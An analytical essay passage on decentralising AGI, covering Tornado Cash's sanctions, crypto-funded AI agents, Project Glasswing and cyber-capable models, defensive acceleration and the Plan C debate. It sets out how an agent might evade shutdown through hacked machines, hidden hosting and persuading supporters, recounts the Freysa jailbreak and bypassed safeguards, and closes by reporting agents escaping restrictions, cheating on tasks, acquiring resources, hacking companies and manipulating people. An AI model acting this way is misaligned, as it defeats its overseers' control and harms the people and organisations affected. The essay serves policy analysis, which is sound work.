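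The judgment is narrow. It did not decide whether Tornado Cash as an organisation could face sanctions, and it did not protect the parts that people could still change, which the developers could disconnect. Willett also suggested that Congress might update the law. The reasoning would not easily extend to an AGI running on someone's servers, because the servers' owner can shut other people out. In March 2025, the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list. The sanctions had lasted about two years and seven months, and the pools had kept running throughout.

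Governments could still prosecute the people who wrote the code. Dutch police arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, in August 2022, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He appealed. In 2023, US prosecutors charged two others, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run a money-transmitting business that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

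The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for blockchain finance, says the conviction carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors want to try Storm again on the two unresolved charges, and Storm has asked the judge to acquit him. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the retrial will begin on 26 April 2027. The law firm Foley & Lardner quotes a Justice Department official who said that developers of neutral tools should not be held responsible for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent. The dispute over Storm is largely about whether he fits that description.

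Giving up control of the pools therefore helped protect the software but not its developers. The threat of prison may discourage others from releasing a system they cannot stop, and for AGI that deterrent could matter more than anything a court does after the release. But the threat does not help once the system is running. Pertsev and Storm, for example, could not have switched off the pools even if a judge had ordered them to.

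### AI agents with their own money

Some developers give AI agents cryptocurrency to spend. Whoever has the secret key to a blockchain account can spend what is in it, so an agent with the key can pay for things without a bank account or a person's approval. Usually the agent's owner has the key too and can take the money back. To prevent this, a developer can have the agent create its key inside secure hardware, a protected part of a chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The chip can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain company Flashbots used such hardware to give an agent sole control of an Ethereum account and a profile on the social network X.

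Such an agent resembles Tornado Cash in that nobody else can spend its money. But Ethereum can practically run only simple programs, and a language model is far too large. The network measures computation in units called gas, and Brownworth and colleagues give a limit of 30 million units per block. A multiplication and an addition together cost eight units. A small model with 1 billion weights needs roughly one of each per weight for every token it writes, so one token would take

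8 × 10⁹ ÷ (3 × 10⁷) ≈ 267 blocks,

or about 53 minutes if nobody else used the network. The agent's reasoning therefore has to happen on ordinary computers, which somebody owns and powers. The secure hardware can keep the owner from reading the key, but not from pulling the plug.

| What the agent needs | What an authority can reach | What is harder to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Cloud companies, which can close its account | Private machines, hacked machines and hosts in countries that refuse to help |
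| A model | The company behind a closed model | A downloaded open-weight model |
| Payment | Exchanges, banks and issuers of dollar-backed tokens | Ether that it sends directly to a willing supplier |
| Internet access | Network providers, once they know where it is | An agent that moves often or hides its location |
| Secure hardware | The chip's maker, which can stop vouching for it | Keys that the agent has already copied elsewhere |

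Cutting off the model is the quickest of these options for agents that use a closed model, as many of Moltbook's did. Payment is a useful target because most suppliers want ordinary money, and an agent usually needs an exchange to convert cryptocurrency into it. In 2022, Circle, which issues a dollar-backed token, froze the tokens held at the sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses, but it had no similar power over ether.

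Agents also have running costs, unlike Tornado Cash, whose users pay a fee for each transaction. Suppose an agent has $50,000 saved and rents eight data-centre chips at $3 an hour each, or $576 a day. It earns $600 a day from customers, so it can run indefinitely. If sanctions drive away 72% of its business, the same fall as Tornado Cash's, its income drops to $168 a day, $408 less than its costs, and its savings run out in about four months. Measures that reduced the use of Tornado Cash without stopping it could therefore shut down an agent that has to pay its bills.

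An AI agent might not have to pay for the computers it runs on. GameOver Zeus obtained hundreds of thousands of computers by infecting them. An agent that could find and exploit software flaws could do the same, and GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks suggest that open-weight models are acquiring these skills. Running a large model across hacked home computers would be slow and easy to notice, but a smaller model could fit on a single gaming machine. A human supporter could also run a copy for free.

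### What the three systems could not do

A delay helps defenders only if they use it better than the system they are trying to stop, and none of these three systems could plan, adapt or persuade anyone. The DAO's stolen ether stayed where it was for 33 days while people argued about it in public. An agent that understood the rules could have looked, before attacking, for a route without a waiting period, or used the 33 days to copy itself and find other sources of money.

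The people behind GameOver Zeus could adapt, but the program on each infected computer could not, so the police and their partners could study it and prepare one coordinated operation. If each computer had run an agent that could recognise the redirection and choose another way to communicate, the same operation might have reached only some of them. Preparing it also involved hundreds of people across police forces and companies, and a capable AI might have deceived any of them or hacked their computers.

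Persuasion would make the greatest difference to a system like Tornado Cash. A few builders kept processing its transactions even though they earned less, and six users went to court. The software did nothing to win this support, but an AGI could explain why it should keep running, hire lawyers, pay hosts and appeal to people who depended on it or had grown fond of it. It would need to persuade only a few of them, since one supporter with suitable hardware can keep a copy running.

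An agent's ability to respond can also make it easier to stop. In November 2024, an agent called Freysa guarded a prize fund under instructions never to release it, while the public paid to send it messages. After 481 failed attempts, someone tricked it into treating the function for paying money out as one for receiving it, and Freysa paid out about $47,000. Tornado Cash could not have been persuaded in this way. Developers can also train an agent to obey a stop order, as DeepMind's proposal would require, whereas nobody could add a stop command to Tornado Cash's pools after 2020. However, the operator of an open-weight model can undo that training.

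## Project Glasswing: do defenders gain more from restricted or wide access?

Supporters of decentralised AGI expect many defenders, each with a capable AI, to protect society better than a few could. This idea had an early test in cybersecurity in 2026, when AI models became so good at hacking that their developers had to decide who should get access to them first.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic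 offered up to $100 million in free use. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls the programme "differential access".

Anthropic kept the weights and could end anyone's access, so the project spread the use of the model without decentralising control over it. A small group could help almost everybody because so many people rely on the same software. For example, Linux runs most servers, and when its maintainers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from it.

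### Ten thousand flaws, far fewer repairs

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

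Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62.4% as serious, which suggests that nearly 3,900 of the flagged flaws are serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Even if all 75 repairs were made in the six and a half weeks after the launch, patching 3,900 at that pace would take more than six years.

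The pace should have risen afterwards, because maintainers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and there were too few people to check reports and write fixes. Giving more people a tool that finds flaws would not have solved that shortage.

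Restricting access also left out many defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group included few organisations from power, water and healthcare. Partly to correct this, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, bringing the total to roughly 200. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that, within the US government, the National Security Agency had the model in April but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, did not.

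The project also concentrated dangerous knowledge in one company. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. It intended to report them as fast as it could, but a less scrupulous company could have exploited them, and so could anyone who stole the list.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, the company had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. On 12 June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and users did not get them back until 1 July. Defenders can therefore lose a closed model overnight because of a decision by a company or a government, which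 can't happen to those who use an open-weight model.

### What attackers would have gained

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of using it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined these two skills separately. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploit-building, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The uncertainty range was three to thirteen months, so the jump was real but its size is less certain.

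The evidence on finding flaws was more ambiguous. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

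If Epoch AI is right, restricting Mythos Preview hurt attackers more than it hurt the defenders who were left out. Attackers lost a much better way to build exploits, while those defenders could still search their own code with commercially available models. But the defenders lost a tool that would have saved reviewers time, because a model that can build an exploit can also prove that a suspected flaw is real.

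### Why defenders may lose ground before they win

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more, the advantage can go to attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. In a land war between small armies, the defender leaves gaps that an invader can slip through, but a large enough defending army can hold the whole border. Software has a similar pattern because a program contains a limited number of flaws, so attackers have few left to find once defenders have repaired nearly all of them.

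A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a program has ten serious flaws, and that attackers and defenders each have the same chance, *p*, of finding any given flaw. They search independently, and defenders repair a share *r* of what they find before an attack. An attacker can use a given flaw with probability *p*(1 − *rp*), so the chance that at least one of the ten is usable is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *rp*))¹⁰.

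| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attackers can get in if defenders repair everything they find | Attackers can get in if defenders repair 80% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better tools first hurt them and then help them. If they repair only 80%, attackers can usually still get in, even after both sides have become excellent at finding flaws. Mozilla's record in April resembles the middle column. The maintainers who had patched 75 of 530 flaws were far below 80%, though many of those flaws had been reported recently.

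The calculation is pessimistic in one respect. Similar models tend to find the same flaws, so attackers will find fewer that defenders have missed. This is one case where everyone using similar models helps, but only if defenders search first and repair what they find.

*The zero-days are numbered* (2026) quotes Mozilla's claim that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Before 2026, the company considered it unrealistic to remove every exploitable flaw, and tried to make attacks too expensive for most attackers. Mozilla's optimism is reasonable for Firefox, which has a professional security team and updates itself on most computers, but harder to justify for software that has neither a security team nor automatic updates.

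### Is half a year enough?

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can download a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models had arrived. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 a month earlier, and simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests.

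Epoch AI's estimate is a little less alarming than that of Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models released before Mythos Preview. A newer comparison suggests a lag of about five months. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, released in June.

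Five to seven months is long enough to repair one flaw. If maintainers take the average two weeks to write a patch, and the finder then waits the usual 45 days or so before publishing the details, users have until about two months after the first report to protect themselves. But thousands of flaws reach the same maintainers at once, and many users take far longer to install updates.

Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview examined 18 recent Firefox patches and built working exploits for 8 of them. It did the same for 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, although Microsoft doesn't publish that code. Open-weight models can now do this too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes $1,000 attacks on Firefox by GLM-5.3 that could let an attacker read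 any file on a user's computer and steal saved passwords once the user loaded a malicious page. Project Glasswing therefore made users who update quickly safer and may have put those who don't in more danger.

October 2026 brought so many critical flaws to light that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a longtime defender of open models, described an exponential rise in recorded flaws and wrote that it would take a long time to level off. He also cited a report that security incident responders were under strain, and took this as a sign that the system was working. That is plausible, since maintainers must know about a flaw before they can repair it. But a disclosure is progress only if users receive the repair before attackers exploit the flaw.

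Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting access now achieves little because freely available models have almost caught up. This underrates what defenders can do in a few months. Mozilla made more than a year's worth of fixes in April alone, four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. That lag is long enough for a large company that maintains its own software and can update it automatically, but too short for an overworked volunteer or a hospital with an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer supplies updates.

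### Networks that no supplier can repair

Even perfect software would leave many organisations open to attack, because each network has its own passwords, settings and connections. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether models could attack a network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Models had become much better at attacking networks in the eight months since April, when Mythos Preview was the first to complete AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended network.

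GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An ordinary criminal could do less with the public version, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

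The public version's safeguards won't protect anyone for long if open-weight models keep catching up. GPT-6 Astra was available by September, so if open-weight models lag by six or seven months, one with similar skills would arrive in spring 2027. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

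The case for wide access is strongest when the weakness is in one organisation's own network. Linux's developers can repair Linux for everybody, but they can't discover that a particular water company has left an old account open. The company has to check for itself or pay somebody to, and a capable AI could test its network far more cheaply than a human team. But the company needs a model that will attempt the attack, and models trained to refuse attackers also refuse defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Since October, a similar Anthropic programme has offered security professionals three levels of access, depending on their work.

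Closed models also have protections against misuse beyond refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 attempts on Astra would still have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. But OpenAI can notice repeated attempts and apply stricter limits to the account, whereas Z.ai can do neither when someone runs a copy of GLM-5.3 on their own machine.

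### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, proposed d/acc, or defensive acceleration, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that people should speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as secure software, better air filtration and early detection of disease, instead of speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy, because Buterin wanted protection that didn't require everyone to trust a powerful authority.

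In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin applied this to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In one of its endings, misaligned AI systems secretly infect almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and then trigger them. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the attackers extraordinary technology while the defenders' technology barely improves. He argued that AI able to design such weapons should also have made medicine and disease detection much better.

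He gave rough figures for airborne diseases. Cleaner air might reduce transmission fourfold, and tests that told people at once that they were infected might reduce it threefold. Strengthening the immune response in people's airways might reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it by

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18 times.

Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. Dividing that by 18 gives about 0.8, and an outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one more. Buterin also expected software security to favour defenders eventually. He concluded that defenders need wide access to good AI, including open-source AI, and that relying on one trusted power to build superintelligence first would be a mistake. He still thought slower AI progress would be safer, because it would leave more time to build defences.

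There are two good answers to this. First, the misaligned AI systems in the scenario already do much of the world's work and advise its governments, so they would probably also design the detectors and vaccines, and could leave weaknesses in them. People would need to be able to check and operate Buterin's defences without trusting the most capable AI. Second, his three reductions multiply only if people install the equipment almost everywhere before the attack. Tests designed for known diseases might also miss a pathogen that spreads silently, and without the threefold reduction from testing, the other two would still leave each measles case infecting two or three people.

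### Software and pathogens

Project Glasswing worked as well as it did because software has properties that biology lacks. A company can copy a repair at almost no cost and send it to millions of computers within days. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and health workers then had to vaccinate people one at a time. Defenders can also use AI to find and remove a program's flaws, but they can't remove the human body's vulnerability to infection in the same way, and the list of possible pathogens is too long to work through. The later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, when defenders have found nearly every flaw, may therefore never arrive in biology.

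A public report of a software flaw puts pressure on its maker to fix it, whereas public instructions for making a pathogen remain useful to an attacker for as long as people are susceptible. The ability to design pathogens should therefore stay restricted, at least until defences that work against many diseases at once are common. People can spread those defences without spreading the capability, since a school can install air filters without an AI that can design a virus. This makes Buterin's case for decentralised defence much stronger than the case for decentralising an AGI's weights.

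Cybersecurity needs both wide and restricted access, depending on what the AI does. Defenders should have wide access to AI that finds flaws in their own code, writes repairs or detects intruders. AI that builds exploits is riskier while millions of people are still waiting for updates, so restricting it makes sense for as long as the restriction works. Industrial machines and medical devices that nobody can update are closer to the biological case. Their owners would gain more from disconnecting them from the internet than from finding more flaws in them.

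### What staged access would require

Staged access gives a capability to a few defenders first and to more people as repairs progress. A developer that plans to publish weights has to finish the early stages before publishing them. Z.ai planned a delay of only two weeks for GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers took the same amount of time, on average, to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

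The length of each stage should depend on how many users have installed the repairs, not on a fixed date. Developers would also have to pay for repairs, not just searches. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million in credits for its own model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, but defenders turned out to be short of people who could check and repair code.

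Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. This was a sensible way to find shared flaws, but it left small hospitals and water companies waiting for access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. That body could reserve places for defenders who are poor or outside the United States, and ensure that no single government could cut them all off at once. Without strict limits on who could see unrepaired flaws, it would become a very valuable target for attackers.

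## Plan C: one leading developer instead of many

Decentralised AGI might be the best choice even if it is dangerous, because every alternative has dangers too. One alternative is for the most careful developers to get ahead of others and use their lead to make AGI safe. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, calls this Plan C. He defended it in *Against SURA* (2026), a post people were still arguing about in December.

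### A pause, a race or a walkout

Alexander sorts strategies into Plan A, which means working for a global pause in AI development, and Plan C, which is what happens without one. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin breaks Plan C into four steps. First, the companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't. Second, when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause, if there is more than one. Third, they put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible. Fourth, they release it just before the less careful companies catch up. Until the release, Plan C keeps training, ownership, weights and operation in very few hands.

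Alexander rejects a position he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). It holds that a company worried about alignment should stop building advanced AI even if its rivals carry on. It also holds that the company's worried employees should resign, including those who work on safety, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries don't.

Alexander would prefer Plan A to Plan C. In a reply to Buterin, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. But he doubts that the first will happen. The common objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* begin with the claim that neither the United States nor China would ever agree to such a plan.

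Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though not pause, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He expects progress to seem fast even then. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies supported the call in September. If all the leading companies slow down together, none of them needs a large lead, whereas Plan C depends on one developer having a large lead. A company can still support both by asking for a slowdown while it keeps racing in case nobody agrees.

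That combination is roughly what Alexander recommends. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees with him but explains Alexander's reasoning in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. In Mowshowitz's account, Plan A needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology for verifying a pause, while Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment. If those people resign, a pause may become a little more likely, but the companies still in the race will be worse. Alexander expects a large share of the good outcomes to come through Plan C, so he thinks the loss would outweigh the gain.

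The disagreement depends on how likely Plan C is to end well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Plan A has a 20% chance of happening and ends well 90% of the time, and that otherwise Plan C happens and ends well half the time. The chance of a good outcome is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58%. If SURA raises the chance of Plan A to 30% but cuts Plan C's success rate by a fifth, to 40%, the chance of a good outcome falls to 55%, so SURA does harm. If Plan C would have ended well only 20% of the time, the same changes raise the chance of a good outcome from 34% to about 38%. Under these assumptions, SURA is the better choice whenever Plan C's success rate without it is below 37.5%.

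People who think alignment is very hard should therefore favour SURA, and people who think a few careful companies can probably manage it should favour Alexander's approach. Mowshowitz agrees that it matters how things go if Plan A fails, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he disputes the assumption that SURA damages Plan C. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans, which would make it the better choice at any success rate.

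### What a lead can buy

Decker (2026) gives an economic argument for Plan C in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Safety takes money and time, whether a company pays for more monitoring or delays training when something looks wrong. A company with no lead and thin profits can't spare much of either. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

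A lead gives a company time to be careful, but the company could spend that time on new products or on extending the lead. The available lead is also short. Even the best open-weight model is only about three months behind, and the developers of closed models are presumably closer than that to one another. Bostrom's example of a control mechanism takes six months to add, which is longer than this lead. Companies may have a larger lead in models they haven't released, but outsiders can't count on it.

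Trying to extend the lead could also make things worse. Suppose two careful companies, A and B, are both 30 months from building dangerous AI, and a careless company, C, is 33 months away. Each can save six months by speeding up.

| Who speeds up | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | Time until dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 3 months | 30 months |
| A | 6 months | 9 months | 24 months |
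| A and B | None | 9 months | 24 months |
| All three | None | 3 months | 24 months |

If A and B both speed up and C doesn't, A and B have nine months to work on alignment, but only if they trust each other enough to pause together. If C speeds up too, nobody gains a lead, and the rest of the world loses six months to prepare.

Suppose that the chance of disaster is 40% with no alignment work and halves with every three months of it. Nine months of work instead of three would then reduce the chance from 20% to 5%, a gain of 15 points. Suppose also that losing six months of preparation adds 10 points to the risk. If A and B are certain to pause together, speeding up is worthwhile only if C has less than a one in three chance of following. If A and B have only an even chance of agreeing to pause, the expected gain is at most 7.5 points, so speeding up isn't worthwhile whatever C does.

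### Buterin's reply

Buterin's main objection is that any company can adopt Plan C by deciding that it is one of the good ones. He compares Alexander's version with that of a technology entrepreneur who openly wants America to dominate. The two differ greatly in tone, but Buterin thinks that in practice both recommend that the good side build powerful AI before the bad side does.

Buterin holds Alexander to a standard from Alexander's earlier writing. In *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, Alexander called logical argument an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works just as well for bad people. Racing to superintelligence is symmetric in this sense, since it works equally well for a company that is wrong about its own virtue. He adds that in many conflicts both sides have good reason to think they are right, and neither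 can safely assume that it deserves to win.

According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin expects that several companies that call themselves safety-focused would each see the others' speed, or their weaker safeguards, as a threat. Each would then have a reason to go faster, keep more secrets and trust fewer outsiders. Companies A and B are in this situation when they can't agree to pause. It can arise even if every company is careful, as long as they doubt one another.

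Buterin also questions whether the leader could align a superintelligent system, separate that system's capabilities from the properties that make it safe, and stay in control during a race, all of which Plan C requires. EconoTimes adds that the leader would seek to halt its rivals' development worldwide, but in Buterin's own four steps the careful companies pause only themselves. To stop everyone else, a company would need something close to the power of a world government.

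Even if the AI turned out to be safe, a small coalition of executives, policy advisers and officials would decide how to use it. Buterin thinks such coalitions tend to get narrower, because secrecy helps them protect their lead. The US government's order to withdraw Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026 suggests that the leading company might not have the final say. A government that can take a model off the market could probably also demand it for itself.

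His last complaint is that plans for sharing AI's wealth mostly concern the developer's own country and would leave people elsewhere with no legally binding claim, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). An American company might promise a farmer in Kenya cheap medicine, but the farmer could not vote in American elections or take the company to court with much hope of success. This objection holds even if everyone at the company is honest, since the next management might not keep the promise.

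In line with his idea of defensive acceleration, Buterin wants many organisations to have defensive AI so that none has a decisive advantage. He also wants cryptographic checks on what developers do, cross-border oversight and wide access to open-weight models. He sympathises with Chinese and other laboratories that publish their weights because open weights make the rest of the world less dependent on a few firms. For the most dangerous systems he suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would split a model's weights physically among several jurisdictions.

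Open weights and the sandbox cannot both protect against the same model, because nobody can split weights that anyone can download. Using both approaches requires someone to decide which models are safe to publish and which belong in the sandbox. Part of *Contra Scott on SURA* considers what Buterin would do if he were more worried about superintelligence and open weights than he is, and the sandbox makes most sense as an answer to that question. He describes his confidence in all of this as medium.

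### Is it surrender to stop first?

Pace quotes Alexander as replying that he has always wanted the two sides to bargain, but that the better side shouldn't surrender when bargaining fails. He hates war, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't want one country to do so while its enemies keep theirs.

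Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what is distinctive about building superintelligence. He imagines a Mexican drug cartel preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens preparing to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartel and then restore democracy. A government that defeated the cartel would be unlikely to reward the citizens. In another example, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone on Earth, and a country builds up a stockpile to stop a worse country from threatening the world with a stockpile of its own.

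A careful company's AI might kill everyone by accident, and Ukraine's army doesn't carry that risk, so Pace's examples are closer on that point. But in his Mexico example, the government can arrest both groups. Alexander wrote Plan C for a world in which no authority can stop all the developers, and in that world condemning both groups may leave the cartel in charge. The best comparison would involve a weapon that endangers its owner's own side and that no authority can confiscate. In that case, neither answer is obviously right.

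Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and he doesn't think Alexander has supplied one. He also argues that advancing capabilities uses up time that everyone needs, that resignations do draw public attention, and that Anthropic isn't following either plan as well as it could. This last criticism weakens the case for staying in the race, since Plan C's benefits depend on companies carrying it out, but it doesn't refute the plan itself.

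A company could also stop for a limited time. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer halt its largest training runs, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else stops. Because the company acts alone at first, it can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as others join. Alexander would rather have companies promise to stop if their rivals do. Irving doubts that this is easier, because a company would later have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies seldom do.

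His proposal has the same difficulty when the company must judge whether its rivals have really failed to respond. A six-week pause that nobody joined would also use up half of a three-month lead. But the staff would have spent those weeks on alignment, which is what Plan C keeps the lead for. The work might be worth less on today's models than on the more dangerous ones to come, but it is certain to happen, whereas a company that promises to pause at the last moment might not do it.

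### One Western project

Plan C could end with a single AGI project in the West, either because one company wins or because a government merges the leading ones. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, examined the second possibility in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the companies would end the race among them. But China might see a single government-backed project as a greater threat and race harder, so the overall effect on racing is unclear.

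Hadshar and Davidson are similarly unsure about security. One project would have fewer sites to protect and would probably get more government help. It would also be a more valuable target, and rivals with no other way to catch up would try harder to steal from it. They tentatively conclude that a merger would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. Each of several projects would have competitors that could resist or expose it, and none could keep advanced AI from everyone else by itself.

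Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group might use such a project to seize a country. People who want to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some coups have failed because those people refused. AI systems that could do their work would remove the need to persuade anyone. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three main dangers. An institution's AI systems might be loyal to its leader instead of to the law. Somebody might secretly build a loyalty into systems that other people then trust. A few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

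Plan C deliberately gives one company exclusive access to the most capable AI. If the company spends nine months making its AI safe before releasing it, nobody outside has anything comparable during that time. More time for alignment lowers the risk from the AI itself but raises the risk that the people who control it will misuse it. Solving alignment doesn't remove the risk of misuse, because an AI that reliably does what the company's leaders want would be ideal for a coup.

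Forethought's suggested protections include training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders search for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. A court or legislature with its own access could notice and respond to a coup attempt. These measures would decentralise the operation slightly but leave the weights with the company, avoiding most of the extra misuse that open weights allow. However, inspections would still require the company's cooperation when it had the most to hide.

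The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought power centralisation about as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Plan C would reduce the danger from weapons and cyberattacks but increase the danger from centralised power.

### When the central operator loses control

Plan C also assumes that a company can contain a dangerous AI within its own systems while working on alignment. In 2026, leading companies failed to do this with less capable AI. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who want to stop the development of superintelligence, review the events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Agents began escaping their restrictions within OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. Groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and in July they hacked other companies. In a similar incident, an Anthropic agent manipulated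 people. OpenAI began to explain the events at the end of July, and in August they turned out to be much worse than its first announcements had implied.

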